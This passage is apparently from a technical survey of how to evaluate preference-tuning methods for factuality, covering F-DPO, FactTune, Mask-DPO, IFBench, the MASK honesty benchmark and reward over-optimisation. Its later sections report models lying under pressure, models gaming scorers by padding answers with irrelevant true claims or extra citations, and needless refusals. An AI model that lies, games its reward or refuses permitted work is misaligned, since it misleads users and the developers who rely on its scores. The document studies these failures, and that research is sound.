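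These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But TruthfulQA's creators reported a similar pattern in 2025. The highest-scoring models were often the most capable ones, the reverse of what they had found in 2021. They argue that the score depends both on knowledge and on a tendency to give the true answer instead of the popular one. If every developer trained for that tendency, most of the remaining differences between models would come from knowledge. A correlation across finished models can't show whether this explanation is right.

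The criticism is strongest for comparisons between different models. When a developer tests one model before and after preference tuning, both versions have much the same knowledge, so a change in the score is less likely to reflect capability. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. The Brier score correlates at 0.955 with accuracy across chat models, but they think it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

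### F-DPO: a case study

Chaduvula and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test F-DPO (factuality-aware direct preference optimisation), which changes both the preference pairs and the DPO loss. GPT-4o-mini labelled pairs from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000. Under the strict labelling prompt, an answer could fail for being vague or incomplete. To get more hallucinated answers, the researchers had a language model insert two or three plausible errors into correct ones.

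Flipping the pairs in which only the winner was hallucinated gave a final dataset of 45,000 pairs. In 20,000, the winner was factual and the loser hallucinated. Both were factual in 15,000 and hallucinated in 10,000.

F-DPO also adds a margin to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big), \quad \text{where} \quad m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

Here $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the winner and away from the loser. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the winner is factual and the loser is hallucinated, and 0 if the two have the same label. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. When $\Delta h$ is 1, the model has to separate the two answers by a further $\lambda$ to reach the same loss. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$.

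This margin is very large. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta[m - \lambda\Delta h])$. In ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, the sigmoid is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.05 by the time $m$ reaches 30. With F-DPO's margin, it is almost exactly 1 at the start and still above 0.99 when $m$ is 30. F-DPO therefore keeps giving a high weight to pairs that differ in factuality long after ordinary DPO would have reduced it.

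The researchers trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, which had labelled the training data, also graded the models' answers, this time with a lenient prompt. It scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates on their own held-out prompts and on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Own prompts: original | Own prompts: standard DPO | Own prompts: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: original | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
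|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the researchers' own prompts, F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than standard DPO for all seven models, and a lower rate than the original model for all but Gemma-2-2B. Both changes to DPO seem to help. For Qwen2.5-14B, flipping alone reduced standard DPO's rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%.

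The evidence that standard DPO makes models hallucinate more is weaker. The hallucination rate rose in five models, but all the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 prompts. If so, only the rises for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are larger than two standard errors. The largest change under standard DPO was a fall in Qwen3-8B's rate.

The improvements from F-DPO nearly vanish on AlpacaEval, partly because most of the original rates were already so low that they couldn't improve much. But Qwen3-8B, which improved most on the researchers' own prompts, got slightly worse there.

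Using the same model to label and grade can inflate the measured gain, and this grader's scores also seem to reflect things other than factuality. When one user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the standard DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1, on the grounds that it promoted illegal and unethical actions, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9. Some of the measured gain in factuality may therefore come from refusals. However, Chaduvula and colleagues found that the grader's scores correlated at 0.8 with human judgments on a sample of answers.

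TruthfulQA gave the researchers a test that didn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. They used it on versions of Qwen2.5-14B.

| Version | MC1 | MC2 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.315 |
| Standard DPO | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.105 | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.099 | 0.306 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on factual answers | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.155 | 0.383 |

F-DPO raised both multiple-choice scores, but its written answers overlapped slightly less with the reference answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on factual answers had the opposite effect. A developer using TruthfulQA would therefore choose F-DPO if they looked only at MC1, but ordinary fine-tuning if they looked only at BLEU-4, the overlap score.

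Chaduvula and colleagues attribute F-DPO's lower BLEU and ROUGE scores to more cautious and concise answers. That is plausible, since both metrics can penalise a short correct answer, but the scores can't confirm it. The MC1 gain is also hard to interpret. DPO trains a model to make certain texts more probable than others, and MC1 measures whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than false ones, so the score could rise without a similar change in what the model writes. The researchers could have settled this by having people grade the truth of the written answers.

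They also report a third multiple-choice score, MC3. It equals MC1 for every version they tested, so it adds no further evidence.

Chaduvula and colleagues say they used 500 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the MC1 gain from F-DPO is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop under standard DPO, from 0.500 to 0.472, is only about 0.9 standard errors. The researchers take this drop as confirmation that preference tuning without factual labels harms factuality, but it is too small to support that conclusion by itself, and MC2 rose slightly under standard DPO. Comparing the scores question by question would be more precise, but the drop would be significant only if the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

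The number of questions is uncertain. With 500 questions scored right or wrong, every MC1 score should be a multiple of 0.002, but 0.585 is not. The researchers may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions. With all 817 questions, the gain would be about 3.5 standard errors and the drop about 1.1, so neither conclusion would change.

### Which training goals does TruthfulQA fit?

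TruthfulQA suits a method that aims to stop a model from repeating common misconceptions. The preference pairs might contrast an answer that corrects a myth with one that repeats it, as in the pair about Canberra and Sydney. The best test is to have the model write its own answers, and to have people or another model that can see the reference answers grade them separately for truth and informativeness. The binary version takes less work and is worth adding if the developer reports results on both the full and cleaned sets.

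The developer also needs to check that none of the benchmark's questions are in the preference pairs. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so the original model may have memorised some of them, which would leave less room for tuning to raise the score.

TruthfulQA is at most a secondary check for a method that aims to make long answers more accurate. In the FLAME experiment, scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version did not reflect the changes in biography accuracy. The benchmark is also a poor test of recall because it has few questions about obscure facts. It can't measure faithfulness to a source text because it doesn't supply one.

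TruthfulQA is a particularly poor test of abstention. The multiple-choice versions don't let the model abstain, and in the free-generation version "No comment" counts as truthful even when the model could have given the right answer. A model that learned to refuse every question would look perfectly truthful to a developer who ignored the informativeness grade.

A developer with one of these other goals can still use TruthfulQA as a guardrail test. If the score clearly falls after tuning, the model may have started repeating more myths, and the developer should read its written answers to find out.

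## Which training methods have been tested on a matching benchmark, and what was found?

Since 2023, researchers have tested several preference-tuning methods on benchmarks that measure what the training targeted. Most helped on prompts like the ones in training. Results on other kinds of prompts were much less consistent, and one tuned model got far worse.

### FactTune: biographies and medical answers

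Tian and colleagues wanted their method, FactTune, to reduce false claims in long answers, so they counted the right and wrong claims in biographies and medical answers about subjects absent from the training pairs. For training, they compared ranking sampled answers by FActScore with ranking them by a model's own confidence, which doesn't require consulting Wikipedia.

To measure confidence, GPT-3.5 splits an answer into claims and turns each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the fraction of replies that give the most common answer. If 15 of the 20 replies are "cello", the score is 0.75. The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores.

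The idea is that a model tends to repeat itself when it knows a fact and to vary its answers when it is guessing. But the procedure, as the paper describes it, doesn't check that the most common answer matches the claim. The false claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute" would lead to the same question and therefore the same score of 0.75.

The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2 7B. The starting model had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers.

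| Training signal | Biographies: precision | Right | Wrong | Medical: precision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.701 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 0.635 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| FActScore | 0.895 | 17.1 | 2.0 | 0.783 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Confidence | 0.846 | 11.3 | 2.1 | 0.704 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

On biographies, both signals cut the number of errors by about 60%. The FActScore signal also added about five correct claims per biography, while the confidence signal removed about one. Precision alone would understate the difference between the two versions.

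The confidence result is useful evidence because the training signal and the test used different ways of judging claims. Training on confidence could not teach the model the quirks of FActScore's fact-checker, yet it raised precision by 14.5 points, three quarters of the gain from the FActScore signal. The confidence signal worked less well on medical questions. With the older Llama-1 7B, medical precision rose only from 0.630 to 0.642, and errors increased slightly. The signal would reward a medical myth if the model were confident about it.

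Tian and colleagues also hired crowdworkers to check answers from Llama-1 before and after training with the FActScore signal. The workers received the title of a Wikipedia article to check against, then counted the facts in each answer and how many were wrong.

| Llama-1 7B answers | Human count: before | Human count: after | FActScore: before | FActScore: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.669 | 0.921 |
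| Medical | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.534 | 0.806 |

The biography gain was about as large by human count (26 points) as by FActScore (25 points). The medical gain was 18 points by human count and 27 by FActScore, so FActScore overestimated it. The main experiment found a medical FActScore gain of only 8 points for Llama-1, perhaps because the human check covered a different sample of answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The workers also used Wikipedia as their source, as FActScore does, so any gaps in it would affect both counts. Still, people who knew nothing about FActScore's formula found far fewer errors after training, which is stronger evidence than a higher FActScore alone.

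Training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained model's answers as less conversational than the starting model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. A preference judge that gives higher scores to conversational answers could have missed the improvement in factuality.

### Do the gains carry over to new topics?

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change of subject than biographies of new people. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics, then asked the model for 183 biographies, a task that was not in the training data.

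Their method also changes DPO. Suppose the winning answer has nine correct sentences and one false one. Ordinary DPO makes all ten more probable, including the false one. It likewise makes every sentence of the losing answer less probable, including the correct ones. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its sentences, so Gu and colleagues could leave out the sentences that teach the wrong lesson:

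$$\log \rho(y_w) \;\rightarrow \sum_{s \,\in\, y_w,\ s \text{ correct}} \log \rho(s), \qquad \log \rho(y_l) \;\rightarrow \sum_{s \,\in\, y_l,\ s \text{ false}} \log \rho(s)$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss for a single sentence, given the text before it. A program called ANAH-v2 classifies each sentence as correct or incorrect. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

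The researchers compared Mask-DPO with their own rerun of FactTune on the same base model. They also tested the untuned Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large as that base model.

| Model | FActScore on Biography | Correct claims per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 30.3 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with FactTune | 38.0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Mask-DPO | 39.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
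| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 40.5 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

The gain carried over to biographies, where FActScore rose by 9.1 points. Gu and colleagues note that this brings the small model close to the 70B one. The two are close in precision, but the 70B model's biographies contain almost twice as many correct claims. Mask-DPO halved the number of errors but also removed more than a quarter of the correct claims. Some of its gain may come from writing less, since models tend to be more accurate in short biographies than in long ones. FactTune kept nearly all the correct claims with precision only 1.4 points lower, a result many users would prefer.

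Gu and colleagues also varied the training data to find out what helps a model generalise. The model scored 65.0% on held-out questions when trained on three questions on each of 894 topics, and 69.0% when trained on the same amount of data spread over 2,682 topics, with one question on each. Training on the full set gave 77.5%. Cutting the set to two thirds gave 71.6% when topics were removed and 73.0% when questions per topic were removed. More topics therefore helped more than more questions per topic, although the lead was only 1.4 points with two thirds of the data.

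Mask-DPO raised the score on held-out questions from 49.2% to 77.5%, as measured by ANAH-v2, the program that also labelled the training data. On the same questions, the FActScore result rose from 19.4% to 25.6%. Both scores improved, but the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable because ANAH-v2 scores whole sentences and FActScore scores single claims.

### Do they carry over to new kinds of question?

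Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two chat models only on biographies and tested them on four tasks. For each model, they used FActScore to rank the responses in about 2,700 preference pairs, and they tried five preference-tuning methods. The table shows the results for DPO. The scores for biographies and FAVA, whose prompts call for open-ended explanations, are FActScores, and those for the other two tasks are accuracy.

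| Test | Prompts | Llama-2-7B: before | After DPO | Llama-3-8B: before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44 | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| FAVA | 100 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 986 | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 946 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |

Both models improved on biographies. FAVA scores rose by only 2 or 3 points, which could be noise with 100 prompts. Accuracy on short questions fell by 3 or 4 points.

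The largest changes were on questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). Llama-3's accuracy fell by 27 points, more than 13 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But Llama-2's accuracy rose by 13 points after the same kind of training, so the results don't show that training on biographies generally makes models accept false premises. Still, a developer who tested Llama-3 only on biographies would have released a model with a serious new fault.

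Yuan and colleagues asked whether the results outside biographies were poor because the training had changed the model too little on other tasks or because it had taught the model something unhelpful. They measured how often the tuned model's answers used a word that the original model would not have ranked first. This happened about three times as often in biographies as in FAVA answers, so they concluded that the training had changed the model too little on other tasks.

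This fits the small gains on FAVA but not a 27-point fall, which requires a large change in behaviour. The word comparison also used Llama-2 answers to FAVA prompts, not Llama-3 answers to false premises. A possible but untested explanation is that Llama-3 learned to supply the information a prompt asks for without questioning it, because every training prompt asked for a biography of a real person.

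To fix this, the researchers added pairs about single facts. They split the training biographies into claims, repeatedly asked the model whether each claim was true, and kept those it answered inconsistently. They turned each of these claims into a pair in which the right verdict was preferred over the wrong one. With these pairs added, Llama-3's accuracy on short questions rose to 77.3%, above its original level, and its accuracy on false premises recovered to 67.3%. But its FAVA score fell back to 69.5, almost the same as before any tuning. Adding pairs in one format seems to help most with questions in a similar format.

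### Training on short answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, trained on short questions instead of biographies. They built FactualBench by having GPT-4 write about 181,000 questions from a Chinese online encyclopedia, and set aside 3,462 of them as a test. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the model, checked them against the reference answer, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones for DPO. The test counts "I don't know" as wrong, so it measures recall.

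The researchers also reran FactTune and FLAME on the same models. The table gives results for Qwen2-7B. The AlpacaEval column shows the win rate against the original model.

| Training | FactualBench | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 52.8% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| FactTune | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| FLAME | 55.2% | 50.4% | 51.7% | 68.3% |
| Short answers | 58.8% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 58.3% |

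Training on short answers raised scores on all seven benchmarks in the study, including three that the table leaves out, but some of the gains are small. The 2.5-point rise on FactualBench is barely larger than its margin of error if we treat the scores as independent, and the 1.7-point rise on TruthfulQA is well within its margin of error. A second model, Baichuan1, improved much more clearly on FactualBench, from 48.2% to 57.4%.

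Zhang and colleagues argue that FactTune and FLAME generalise poorly because they train on open-ended prompts. The table supports this for short questions. However, FactTune and FLAME aim to make long answers more accurate, and none of the seven benchmarks counts the true and false claims in long answers. From this table alone, a developer would conclude that FactTune has no effect, although it raised precision in three other experiments. The study also didn't test whether training on short answers makes biographies more accurate.

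A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would choose FLAME, which won 68.3% of its comparisons with the original model on that benchmark. But FLAME did slightly worse than the original model on FactualBench.

### Where the winning answers come from

Two of these studies also help explain why a model in the FLAME experiment got worse after training on winners it had written with the help of retrieved passages. Gu and colleagues similarly showed Llama-3.1-8B a reference document when it wrote the winners but not the losers. After training, its ANAH-v2 score on held-out questions fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. Its answers contained more correct claims than before, but also many more false ones.

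Lin and colleagues suggested that training a model to prefer answers from another source teaches it to state facts it doesn't know. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests instead that accuracy falls because the preferred and rejected answers come from different models. When they used GPT-4's correct answers as the preferred ones and Baichuan1's own wrong answers as the rejected ones, Baichuan1's accuracy on FactualBench fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. When the rejected answers also came from GPT-4, accuracy was 49.1%.

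If unfamiliar facts in the winners had caused the collapse, it should have happened both times. More likely, the winners and losers in the first set differed in style, and the model learned the style. Lin and colleagues' explanation could still hold for biographies, which involve more obscure details than these popular encyclopedia questions.

### Faithful summaries

A method that aims for faithfulness needs a test that compares the answer with its source text. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* describes one such method, in which a model wrote two similar summaries of each document, such as its most probable and second most probable. Two scorers that need little compute compared the summaries with the document, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which both scorers rated the same summary higher. The summaries in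 a pair shared most of their words, so the model had less opportunity to learn style instead of faithfulness.

After DPO on these pairs, the researchers measured faithfulness with AlignScore, a program that checks whether the document supports the summary. They had not used AlignScore in training. They also computed ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, against human-written reference summaries, and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the overall quality of summaries before and after tuning. XSUM contains news articles, and TL;DR contains Reddit posts.

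| Data and model | AlignScore: before | After | ROUGE-L: before | After | Win rate of tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4% |
| XSUM, GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2% |
| XSUM, LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0% |
| XSUM, DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 47.2% |
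| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 | 93.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 46.8% |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 43.4% |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 89.1 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 40.8% |

In all eight rows, AlignScore rose and ROUGE-L fell. The judge preferred the original summaries in seven of them. A developer who used either ROUGE-L or the judge would have concluded that the method failed.

The fall in ROUGE-L matters less than it seems, because some human-written reference summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support, and a faithful model should not copy those. The judge's verdicts deserve more attention. When asked for reasons, the judge tended to favour more detailed summaries, and the tuned models had left out details to reduce the risk of error. The two newest models gained under 3 points in AlignScore, which may not be worth the loss of detail. AlignScore also works in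 much the same way as one of the two training scorers, so it isn't a fully independent check.

In the same experiment, the researchers compared their models with versions trained on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. This training had lowered AlignScore for all three models they could compare, in BART from 84.9 to 73.1. GPT-4o-mini still preferred these models' summaries to the more faithful ones about three times out of five, so the training would have looked successful if judged by those preferences alone.

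### Instructions that a program can check

The same problems occur when developers train for goals other than factuality. A common one is getting models to follow exact instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences or a list of words to include. A short program can check whether an answer complies. IFEval, the most widely used benchmark for this, has 25 types of instruction.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 instruction types without teaching them to follow instructions in general. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new instruction types, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. Several leading models of the time scored below 50% on it, though many small models scored above 80% on IFEval. The researchers attribute the difference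 to overfitting, but they also deliberately chose difficult instructions, so the difference doesn't measure overfitting alone.

The researchers then used online reinforcement learning to train Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. The training prompts used IFEval's instruction types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The checking programs supplied the reward. In another version, the researchers also adjusted the reward according to whether a reward model scored the answer highly.

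| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with checking programs | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with checking programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training with the checking programs taught the model to follow types of instruction it had not seen, as measured by IFBench. IFEval alone couldn't have shown this, since the model had practised all of its types. Judged by AlpacaEval alone, training would have seemed to fail, but the benchmark was useful as a guardrail test because it revealed a real drawback. GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's answers to the underlying request lower, because the model gave too much priority to the added instruction. Including the reward model recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

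Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with online reinforcement learning on the same prompts. In the DPO data, each preferred response followed every instruction in the prompt and each rejected response broke at least one. Both methods started from the same version of Tülu 3. The model trained with DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval, and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.7. On IFBench, they scored 29.3 and 30.6. IFBench has 300 prompts, so the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points if we treat the scores as independent, which is too large to show which method is better. A developer who used only IFEval would have concluded that reinforcement learning was far better at teaching models to follow instructions, but much of its advantage may apply only to familiar types of instruction.

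Training on a few types of instruction can still help with others. *VerIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning on five broad types and found improvements on most of IFEval's categories, including some that the training data didn't cover. The improvements were larger for the types that were in the training data.

Testing on held-out biographies is like testing on new IFEval prompts, because the task is the same as in training and only the subject is new. A claim about factuality in general needs a benchmark more like IFBench, with kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

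### Refusing harmful requests

A developer may also use preference pairs to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, by marking a refusal as better than a helpful answer. Developers then need to test both how many dangerous requests the model refuses and whether it refuses safe ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first test. XSTest is one test of needless refusal. It includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

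In an invented example, a model initially refuses 75% of harmful requests and 10% of safe requests that sound dangerous. Training with method A raises these rates to 95% and 12%, while method B raises them to 98% and 60%. The choice of test can change which method a developer picks. A developer who tests only harmful requests would choose method B, but testing the safe requests too would show that method B mostly taught the model to react to alarming words.

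Other tests would also mislead. A set of ordinary trivia questions contains no questions that a model should refuse, so scores on it would hardly change under either method. A helpfulness judge might penalise justified refusals along with needless ones. A factuality judge can give credit for a refusal, as GPT-4o-mini did when it graded an F-DPO model's refusal to help break an agency's encryption.

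### Honesty under pressure

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, is a better match for methods that aim for honesty. It compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The researchers keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private to detect models trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A prompt might put the model under pressure by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a lower figure.

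A language model extracts the figure or the yes-or-no answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. A model that gives 11.4% when asked neurally and 4% in the press statement has an accurate belief and has lied. A model that gives 13% both times is inaccurate but honest. A test of factual recall would pass the first model and fail the second, whereas a test of honesty should do the opposite. Developers do confuse accuracy with honesty. Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models described its honesty tests as measuring whether the model gave accurate information.

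The benchmark uses six kinds of pressure prompts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also describes the benchmark, some ask a model to invent statistics, write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Others test whether it will repeat a falsehood it has already told, or hide facts that appear only in its private instructions.

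In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's result 83.6% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama-2 models more honest, neither of which was preference tuning. They added an instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7B model and 8.8 points for the 13B model. They also trained a small set of extra weights to move the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when told to be honest, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. The instruction worked better than training for the 7B model, so such an instruction would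 be a useful baseline for developers who tune a model for honesty.

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so an evasive answer counts the same as an honest one. No model in the main comparison gave an honest answer in more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question or had no consistent belief in more than a quarter of them. Some of the gains for the Llama-2 models could also come from evasion. If the preferred responses in a developer's preference pairs are often evasive, tuning could raise the score without increasing the number of honest answers. The developer should therefore report honest answers, lies and evasions separately.

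## What goes wrong when training and test use the same scorer?

Suppose a developer trains a model to get higher scores from VeriScore and then tests it with VeriScore. A higher test score could mean that the model has become more factual or that it has learned something else that VeriScore rewards. The test can't separate the two, because the scorer will repeat any mistakes it made in training.

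### Over-optimisation

A scorer can track a property well on ordinary answers but stop tracking it once a model is trained to raise the score. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly, as a stage at which raising the stand-in score lowers the true score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the large one as well. Both scores rose at first, but later the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

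In one version of the experiment, the language model wrote $n$ answers and the small reward model picked the best. The large model's score then followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Random errors in the small model can't explain this. Under simple assumptions, they would make the true gain smaller than the measured one, but they wouldn't turn it into a loss. The small model must also have made systematic mistakes that optimisation could find.

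DPO is also vulnerable to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that a similar curve fitted DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length during training didn't remove the problem.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the harmful scoring mistake was giving undeserved credit for something the model could learn to do. The paper used a task on which a program can calculate the true score exactly, and training on that score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871. The model was also trained on a faulty score that measured only recall, so it lost nothing by adding things that didn't belong. It learned to cite more, and its faulty score reached 0.974 while its true score was 0.692. The drop from 0.731 may be chance,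 but a developer who saw only the 0.974 would have thought the model almost perfect. Another faulty checker gave scores far below the true ones (0.619 and 0.458 in two runs), but training on it still raised the true score to 0.875 and 0.840.

VeriScore rarely gives credit to false claims, but it gives full credit to true ones that don't answer the question.

### Meta's experiment with VeriScore as the reward

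Chen and colleagues had this problem when they used VeriScore as a reward in online reinforcement learning. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was high in factual precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

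They therefore designed a reward with three parts. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which VeriScore supports $F$, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first part is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This also discourages very short answers, since one true claim scores 0.50 and ten score 0.91. The second part rewards detail, with each further claim adding less than the one before. The third part checks relevance and general quality. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the new answer is better. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

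The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers to about 3,000 prompts. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts, sampling four answers to each. They repeated the training with different parts of the reward switched on. GPT-4o judged each version against the original model, and the table gives averages over the six sets of test prompts.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
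|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

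A developer who chose by precision would pick the version trained on precision and detail, which has the lowest win rate in the table. Also reporting the detail level wouldn't help much, because this version makes more supported claims than all but one of the others. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that general statements that were true but had little to do with the question had inflated both numbers.

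The main model is the version trained on precision and relevance, with the formula's detail term switched off. Its precision was 6.4 points lower than the padded version's, but GPT-4o preferred it to the original model slightly more than half the time. It also made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and a quarter more supported ones.

The relevance term is quite weak. Suppose one answer stays on the subject, has 14 supported claims out of 20 and beats the original model's answer. Another goes off the subject like the Wildes answer, has 39 supported claims out of 40 and loses to the original model's answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the first gets a reward of about 0.79 and the second about 0.99. The relevance term can change which answer gets the higher reward only when their precision is similar. Including it still raised the win rate by 11 points, perhaps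 because the four answers to a prompt usually don't differ that much.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO, on pairs chosen for their difference in precision. Its precision was 67.8%, which was 22.8 points above the original model's and practically the same as the main model's. But its win rate was only 37.8%, which a comparison of the two models' precision would not have shown.

This doesn't show that DPO is the worse method, since the DPO pairs didn't reflect relevance. A fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning on precision only, which had a win rate of 43.5%. So about two thirds of the gap between DPO and the main model appeared only when the researchers added the relevance term. DPO pairs that reflected relevance might have closed some of it too.

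GPT-4o's preferences also depend on style, so the low win rates don't measure irrelevance alone. But another group saw a similar problem. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained on VeriScore tended to write more superficial, higher-level descriptions than one trained on a yes-or-no factuality reward. The evidence is a set of example answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

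### What new prompts can reveal

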